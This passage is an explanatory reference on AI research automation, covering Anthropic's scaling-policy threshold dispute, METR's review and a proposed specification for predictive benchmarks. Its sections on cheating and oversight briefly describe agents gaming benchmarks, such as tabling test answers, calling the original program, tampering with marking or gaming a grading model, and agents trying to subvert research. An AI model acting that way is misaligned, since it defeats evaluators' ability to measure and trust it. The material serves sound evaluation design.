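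METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had had only the evidence in the risk report. It agreed because more evidence had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. This reasoning is sensible, but a company can't use it to decide whether to release a model, because that evidence only appears after release. METR recommended larger and more detailed surveys, and other measurements that would give earlier warning.

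Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on February 24. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old version as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training once AI reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved at Anthropic, adds that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

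Under the new version, crossing the research threshold doesn't by itself halt development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursuing certain goals from a public roadmap. The July text lists ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of internal AI development that AI systems check for suspicious behaviour, and systematic tests of whether Claude behaves as the company intends. Anthropic promises to delay development only in narrower cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

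If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Anthropic decides whether a model is past the threshold, so it also largely decides when this requirement takes effect. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review earlier. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August risk report.

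### A factor of 1.97

By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before. The rating now depended on the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

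*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the risk report, which METR saw and which was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

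That criticism is fair. On an index that used to rise by 15 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year. The margin of error on a single model's score in Epoch AI's public index is about three points either way. Nobody could measure the pace precisely enough to know whether it was above or below 2, yet the public wording put it on one side.

METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. A late warning would have delayed the safeguards and outside review that come with it.

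### A doubling that Anthropic expects

Anthropic's position changed over the following weeks. In a stock-market filing on November 2, the company said it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Three days later, METR published its estimate that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing again to say it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

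Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argued on November 6 that METR's findings already seemed to put Anthropic over the threshold. The policy only requires that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, which is a low bar.

Anthropic nevertheless had good reasons not to say it had observed a doubling. Some of METR's analyses put the speed-up well below 2. METR also compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If, for example, the index rose by 15 points a year over that period but by 18 at its fastest sustained rate, METR's main estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

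It also makes sense for an early warning to rely on an expectation. Telling a lasting doubling from one unusually good release takes a year or more of model releases, and the security projects that the policy calls for take time to build. If Anthropic had waited until the doubling was beyond dispute, its safeguards might not have been ready in time for the models that needed them.

Outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic gave METR forecasts for a future model, but the public version of METR's assessment doesn't include them. The timing is also hard to explain from the public record. The policy already said "observe or expect" in July, so Anthropic could have declared the threshold met in August, when its private estimate of the speed-up was just below 2 and it thought the true figure might be higher. Newer models may have given it much better grounds by November. Mowshowitz notes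 that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, which could mean a figure well below or well above the threshold.

A company can tell whether a model passed a test, but a saturated test no longer measures what the policy is meant to detect. Replacing the benchmark score with a rate of progress came closer to measuring it, but the rate depends on which benchmarks and baseline period are used and how much of the progress is credited to AI. Anthropic clarified its definition in April and changed it again in July, and people who accepted the final wording still disagreed about whether the company had met it.

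A company can reduce the damage by making less depend on a single threshold. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards at each. It had already done something similar when AI R&D-4 became hard to rule out. Starting with Opus 4.5, it promised a report on sabotage risk for every new frontier model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the new model had crossed the threshold. That trigger only requires comparing two models, which benchmarks can usually do.

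## What would make a benchmark a better predictor

Evaluators have fixes for most of the faults that make benchmarks poor predictors of AI research automation, but the fixes are expensive and some conflict with each other.

### Tasks drawn from real research

Test designers usually pick tasks that a program can mark and that models are close to solving. In a January note for METR, Kwa describes METR's tasks as mostly things that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years, and acknowledges that this could bias the selection. Even a fair score on such tasks doesn't show how much of a researcher's job a model could do, because nobody knows what share of the job the tasks represent.

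A benchmark designer could draw tasks at random from a record of what researchers at an AI company did over several months. Some of the tasks would be impossible to turn into tests, and the designer should report how many. Suppose the designer draws 200 tasks of equal length, 120 of them can be turned into tests, and a model passes 90. Its success rate on the tests is 75%. On all 200 tasks, it could be anywhere from 45%, if the model would fail the other 80, to 85%, if it would pass them all. Publishing that range would show forecasters how much of the job the benchmark leaves out.

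A random sample of tasks includes many short, easy ones, which don't help to distinguish between strong models. The designer can sample more of the long tasks and then weight the results to match the true proportions of long and short tasks, as pollsters do when they interview extra people from a small group.

The main difficulty is that a company would have to show outsiders its confidential projects, and its researchers would have to write down context they normally keep in their heads. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) shows that some companies will license their private code for testing, though it covers ordinary software and has only ten tasks. The best entry, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 38.8%. The 640 scored runs work out to eight per task for each combination of model and scaffold. If a model's repeated runs on a task nearly always have the same result,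 the margin of error on the 38.8% is about 30 percentage points either way, close to what one run per task would give.

### Tasks far beyond current models

Joel Becker of METR told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays people at least $50 an hour. Many experienced programmers would also have to quit their jobs to do it.

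Even 160-hour tasks would soon be too short. If the best models now have time horizons of about 40 hours and horizons keep growing tenfold a year, a suite needs 400-hour tasks to last one year and tasks of about 4,000 hours, or two years of human work, to last two. Timing a person on a 400-hour task just once would cost at least $20,000.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, avoids part of this problem by reusing existing software. The agent must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program on any input. The 25 programs include tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. Because the original program works, the designers know the task is possible without writing a solution themselves, and a computer can check the agent's program by comparing its outputs with the original's.

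Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would take 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit in the MirrorCode benchmark with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251 and passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but this counts as a failure because MirrorCode requires every test to pass. Benchmark designers should therefore publish the share of tests passed as well as the strict result, so that readers can distinguish a model that nearly succeeded from one that made little progress.

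Long tasks need large budgets. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The public leaderboard allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt, with three attempts at each of 30 tasks. Testing one model would cost about $23,000 if each of the 90 attempts cost as much as gotree, or $234,000 if each cost as much as the 19-day run.

When MirrorCode came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 already led with a score of 56%, according to The Decoder, though every model failed on the most complex programs. The benchmark also has no measured human times. Epoch AI's estimate of how long gotree would take a person spans a factor of 8.5, which is about three doublings, or 11 months of progress at the recent rate. A high score is good evidence that a model can organise a large piece of software, but not that it can decide what is worth building, because rebuilding a program from its behaviour is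 an unusually well-specified task.

### Timing insiders as well as outsiders

METR times people who are new to the code, but a company needs to know how long the tasks would take its own researchers.

Measuring the ratio of the two times on a modest number of tasks would help a lot. Barry found that 80% of individual timings fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.86 in the natural logarithm of time. If one insider and one outsider attempt each of 30 tasks, and the errors are independent, the 95% margin on the average ratio is a factor of:

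exp(1.96 × √2 × 0.86 / √30) ≈ 1.5

With ten tasks, the factor is about 2.1. Either would improve on METR's range of 5 to 18, which comes from its own code.

Insiders are hard to time because they may already have solved the problem. The best source would be a record of how long the problem took to solve when it first came up, if the company kept one. A colleague on the same project could attempt it instead, but that would take time away from research.

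Estimates of task length should also include failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. Kwa's note mentions survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that can account for them. A benchmark could publish task lengths with and without failed attempts, so forecasters can see how much including them changes the estimates.

### Graders who would have to use the work

The SWE-bench study found that people would send back a lot of the work that passes automatic tests. A benchmark could instead have experts judge whether they would use the work, but the score would then depend on which experts did the judging.

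At least two of them should grade each piece independently, and the benchmark should report how far they agree beyond chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each accept 20% of the work. If they accepted pieces at random, they would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The graders often disagree about which few pieces are acceptable, even though they agree on 80% of pieces overall.

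The graders should also see human work mixed in without labels. In Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart, each model got about the same context as a new hire, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without help. That is a realistic test, but a new hire might also fail to produce acceptable work on the first attempt, so the graders need human work for comparison.

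Expert grading is slow. If an expert takes 20 hours to grade one PaperBench submission, having two experts grade every submission takes 2,400 hours for a single model that attempts each of 20 papers three times. PaperBench's language-model grader is far cheaper. A reasonable compromise is to have experts grade a random sample and check the model's grades against theirs. This check should be repeated with each new generation of agents, which may have learned to write submissions that the grading model scores too highly.

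### Recording how the agent searches

Evaluators should report scores at several budgets of time and computing power, because a final score doesn't show whether the agent was still improving. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) goes further and measures how agents search for improvements.

Six research agents worked on 18 machine-learning tasks on subjects such as privacy, fairness and learning from little data. On each task, an agent started with published code and had 100 runs of the experiment to improve it. All six agents used the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same software for editing code and running experiments, so differences in their results should come from how they chose what to try next.

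Zou and colleagues recorded twelve measures in addition to the final score:

| Aspect of the run | Measures |
|---|---|
| Where the agent looks | How far it gets from the starting code, how widely its versions spread, how many distinct kinds of solution it tries, and how many directions it explores |
| Whether gains are real | Gap between the improvement on visible data and on hidden test data |
| Reliability | Share of steps that produce a valid result |
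| Timing of gains | First improvement, best improvement, average best-so-far score, and share of the gain made in the second half |
| Cost | Tokens and hours |

To measure distance, a small model turns each version of the code into a list of numbers, e. "Reach" is the greatest distance from the starting code that the agent gets to at any step t:

reach = max over t of ‖e(t) − e(start)‖

The timing measures are simpler. If an agent improves the visible score by 0.12 after 50 steps and by 0.20 after 100, it made 40% of its gain in the second half, so it would probably have improved further with more time.

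Agents that improved early, moved far from the starting code and kept to a few directions tended to get better final scores. Token use, running time and the variety of their solutions had no significant association with the score. The link with early improvement is partly a result of how the agents work, because each keeps its best version and so can't lose early gains. The top agent, which used a complicated tree search, was one of the slow starters. It scored 0.193, while a simple loop that kept any helpful change scored 0.192.

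These results come from only one underlying model, so they can't show which search habits will matter for stronger models. The measures are still worth copying because they take almost no extra work once the runs are done. For example, the gap between visible and hidden results would reveal gains that came from noise, like GPT-5's on the NanoGPT speedrun. Forcing all agents to share one code editor handicaps any agent designed around its own tools.

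### Private tasks and cheating

Once tasks are public, companies can train on them or on close imitations. Keeping the tasks private helps, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. Faults are common. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI recently graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four more. A private benchmark therefore needs an independent auditor who can see everything. Its maker can also publish tasks when it retires them.

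Of MirrorCode's 25 programs, 22 are public and three are private. Models have probably seen the original code of many of them in training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised. This is reassuring, but three private programs are too few to measure how much higher the public scores are than the private ones.

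Its protection against cheating is stronger. An agent could store the right answers to the example tests in a table, so about 34% of the tests are hidden. The agent could also call the original program instead of rebuilding it, so Epoch AI copies the agent's code to a separate machine that doesn't have the original. To prevent the agent from interfering with the marking, the marking happens where the agent can't reach it. Epoch AI then explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

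These protections work because the correct output is known exactly. If the task is to find out why a model learns slowly, a designer can't hide a third of the right answers. People have to read the agent's logs instead, and the benchmark should report the score with and without the suspicious runs.

### What a 99% horizon would take

Research that nobody checks needs much higher reliability than 50% or 80%. If a project depends on 50 delegated results and each is right 98% of the time, the chance that all are right is 36%.

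Kwa's estimate that a 99% time horizon requires about 300 diverse tasks in each range of lengths agrees with a standard calculation. A model whose true success rate is s passes n independent tasks in a row with probability sⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is above s, an evaluator needs sⁿ to be less than 0.05, which means n must be greater than ln 0.05 / ln s:

| Success rate to confirm | Tasks the model must pass without a failure |
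|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |

Covering a single range of task lengths would take 300 unrelated tasks, more than METR's entire January 2026 suite. The tasks have to be diverse because real use will include kinds of work that make the model fail in ways no test anticipated. METR's weighting counts a family of four similar tasks as two, so a designer who wrote tasks in families of four would need 600.

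At $50 an hour, having one person attempt each of 300 eight-hour tasks costs $120,000. For 40-hour tasks it costs $600,000, and for 160-hour tasks $2.4 million. Those amounts exclude failed attempts, second attempts and the work of writing the tasks.

The marking also has to be almost perfect. If 1% of the tasks are faulty, a flawless model fails three of the 300 and looks the same as a model that makes mistakes 1% of the time. If 0.1% are faulty, there is a 74% chance that the set contains no faulty tasks, which is why Kwa asks for a fault rate far below 1%. Widely used tests have been much worse. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, contain errors. Marking that wrongly accepts bad work is just as harmful, since a model that is right 97% of the time could then appear to reach 99%.

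Nobody is likely to build such a suite soon for most kinds of research. A company whose agents already complete thousands of tasks could get similar evidence by having experts check the agents' work on a random sample of 300. That would be cheaper than inventing tasks, and it would measure performance on real ones.

### What companies could record

A benchmark of any quality needs an outcome to predict. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for following the automation of AI research, and only the first is a set of benchmark scores:

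| Source | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; the compute needed to reach a fixed score |
| Surveys | Staff reports of AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work at each level of review; attempts by AI to subvert the research |
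| The company as a whole | The number, seniority and performance of researchers; how compute is divided between activities; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

Several of these metrics are meant to show whether people can still oversee the research. The time records and defect rates look most useful for checking a benchmark's predictions. Time records would show which kinds of work researchers have stopped doing, and defect rates would show whether problems later turn up in the agents' work. Both are among the harder metrics to collect, because time tracking raises privacy problems and Chan and colleagues rate defect review as the most laborious of the oversight metrics.

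The metrics that are easy to collect are harder to interpret. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on researchers, so compute makes up 75% of the total. If it doubles its compute spending to train a larger model, that share rises to 86%, even though researchers have handed over no more work to AI. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics for this reason. A rising compute share would be stronger evidence of automation if researchers were also spending fewer hours on experiments.

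Comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks would complement a benchmark particularly well. If AI alone does as well as the mixed team, people no longer add anything to that kind of task. If the mixed team does much better, a high score for AI alone doesn't yet mean that a company can do without researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that such results are hard to compare over time because the people differ from one study to the next.

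### Testing the predictions

All of these features should make a benchmark more realistic, but a realistic benchmark can still forecast badly. The way to find out is to make predictions and check them:

1. Choose an outcome that doesn't come from a benchmark, such as uplift in a randomised trial or agents' success rate on delegated tasks of four to eight hours.
2. When a new model comes out, run the benchmark and record a numerical prediction of the outcome. Record a second prediction that uses only a general capability index and the release date.
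3. Wait for people who don't know the predictions to measure the outcome.
4. Compare the errors of the two predictions over many models.

The Brier score is a suitable measure of error for predictions of success or failure. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. Suppose the index alone predicts that agents will succeed at 50% of delegated tasks, the benchmark predicts 40%, and they succeed at 35%, the rate OpenAI reported for its longer tasks in October. The Brier score is 0.250 for the index and 0.35 × 0.6² + 0.65 × 0.4² = 0.230 for the benchmark. A prediction of exactly 35% would have scored 0.2275, so the benchmark removed most of the avoidable error.

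Nguyen and Fithian used such measures in their held-out test, but all the tasks in that test came from METR's suite. Testing predictive validity requires outcomes from real work.

The comparison with a general index matters because newer models are better at almost everything. Nearly any benchmark will rank a 2026 model above a 2024 one, but sorting the models by release date would do the same. For forecasting, a research benchmark is worth running only if it correctly predicts something that the index gets wrong.

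The most informative cases are pairs of models that the general ECI and Epoch AI's index of software benchmarks rank differently. Jaeho Lee gives an example in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software index. If researchers randomly assigned to Fable 5.1 got more engineering done than those assigned to Astra, that would count in favour of the software index. One pair could easily favour the software index by luck, but if neither index were the better predictor, five independent pairs would all favour it about 3% of the time.

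Index scores also change after publication, so a fair test has to use the scores from when the forecaster made the prediction. Mantell and Stewart's October newsletter lists Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166.

So far, there are very few outcomes to test a benchmark's predictions against. METR's November pilot compared two models on one research task. OpenAI has published success rates for two bands of task length at two dates. Hua's study covers seven changes of model, but in ordinary programming. METR's earlier trials mostly compared working with AI to working without it, and the later trial's estimate was too uncertain to distinguish most successive models. Together, these studies provide about a dozen outcomes, depending on how one counts, in several different units.

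Even with ten models that had comparable outcomes, the correlation between benchmark and outcome after controlling for the general index would have to be above about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Real differences between two decent measures of ability are likely too small to produce a correlation that high.

Evaluators could get more outcomes by running trials with older models that are still available. Twenty people working for eight hours at $100 an hour cost $16,000, which is less than one person's attempt at a 400-hour task. The predictions would be less convincing because the benchmark's designers would already know roughly how good those models were. A trial of twenty people might also be too small. Even so, these trials would be a more sensible use of money than building another suite that nobody checks against real work.

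The best outcome data are inside AI companies. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR was at least able to publish its main conclusions and a table of which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A similar arrangement could work for predictions. Forecasters would submit them to a reviewer with access to the company's records, who would publish only the size of the errors. For several of their metrics, Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which might publish figures for the whole industry.

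A benchmark can also stop predicting well if companies start training for the kinds of tasks it contains, because scores can then rise without a matching change in the outcome. Researchers therefore need to keep comparing scores with outcomes for each generation of models.

### A specification

The specification below and the table after it are this reference's own synthesis. The numbers in it are judgment calls.

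A benchmark for predicting AI research automation should meet these requirements:

1. **Real work.** Draw tasks at random from records of research at AI companies, weighted by hours. Report the share that could not become tests.
2. **Difficulty.** Include enough long tasks that the best model fails at least half of those in the longest band. Report no success rate higher than the number of tasks can support.
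3. **Human times.** Time outsiders on as many tasks as possible and insiders on at least 30. Publish failed attempts.
4. **Usable results.** Have two experts judge, without knowing who did the work, whether they would use it. Publish their agreement beyond chance and the acceptance rate for human work.
5. **Budgets.** Report results at several budgets, the largest lasting at least several days, and include the cost of compute.
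6. **Privacy.** Keep most tasks private, give an independent auditor full access, and publish tasks on retirement.
7. **Cheating.** Mark the work where the agent can't interfere, use hidden tests, and try to break the marking before release. Report scores with and without suspicious runs.
8. **Predictions.** Record forecasts of a real outcome for each new model, and publish their errors beside those of a general index.

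| Requirement | RE-Bench | PaperBench | TasteVal | FML-bench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real work | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Difficulty | No | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Yes, at release |
| Human times | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Usable results | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Budgets | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Privacy | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
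| Cheating | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Predictions | No | No | No | No | No |

"Partly" for real work means that designers based the tasks on actual research but chose them by hand. MirrorCode gets a "no" because its tasks are software projects, and few people have to rebuild a program without seeing its code. The two "unclear" entries are for benchmarks whose main results come from models now well behind the best. TasteVal's "yes" for privacy means only that its tasks are secret.

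The marks should not be added up, because the requirements are not equally important and a benchmark can be useful for one part of the job. Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work would do best in the rows where the five benchmarks do worst, because it uses real jobs and judges the results by the standards for employees. But the trial is small, and most of its tasks are not AI research.
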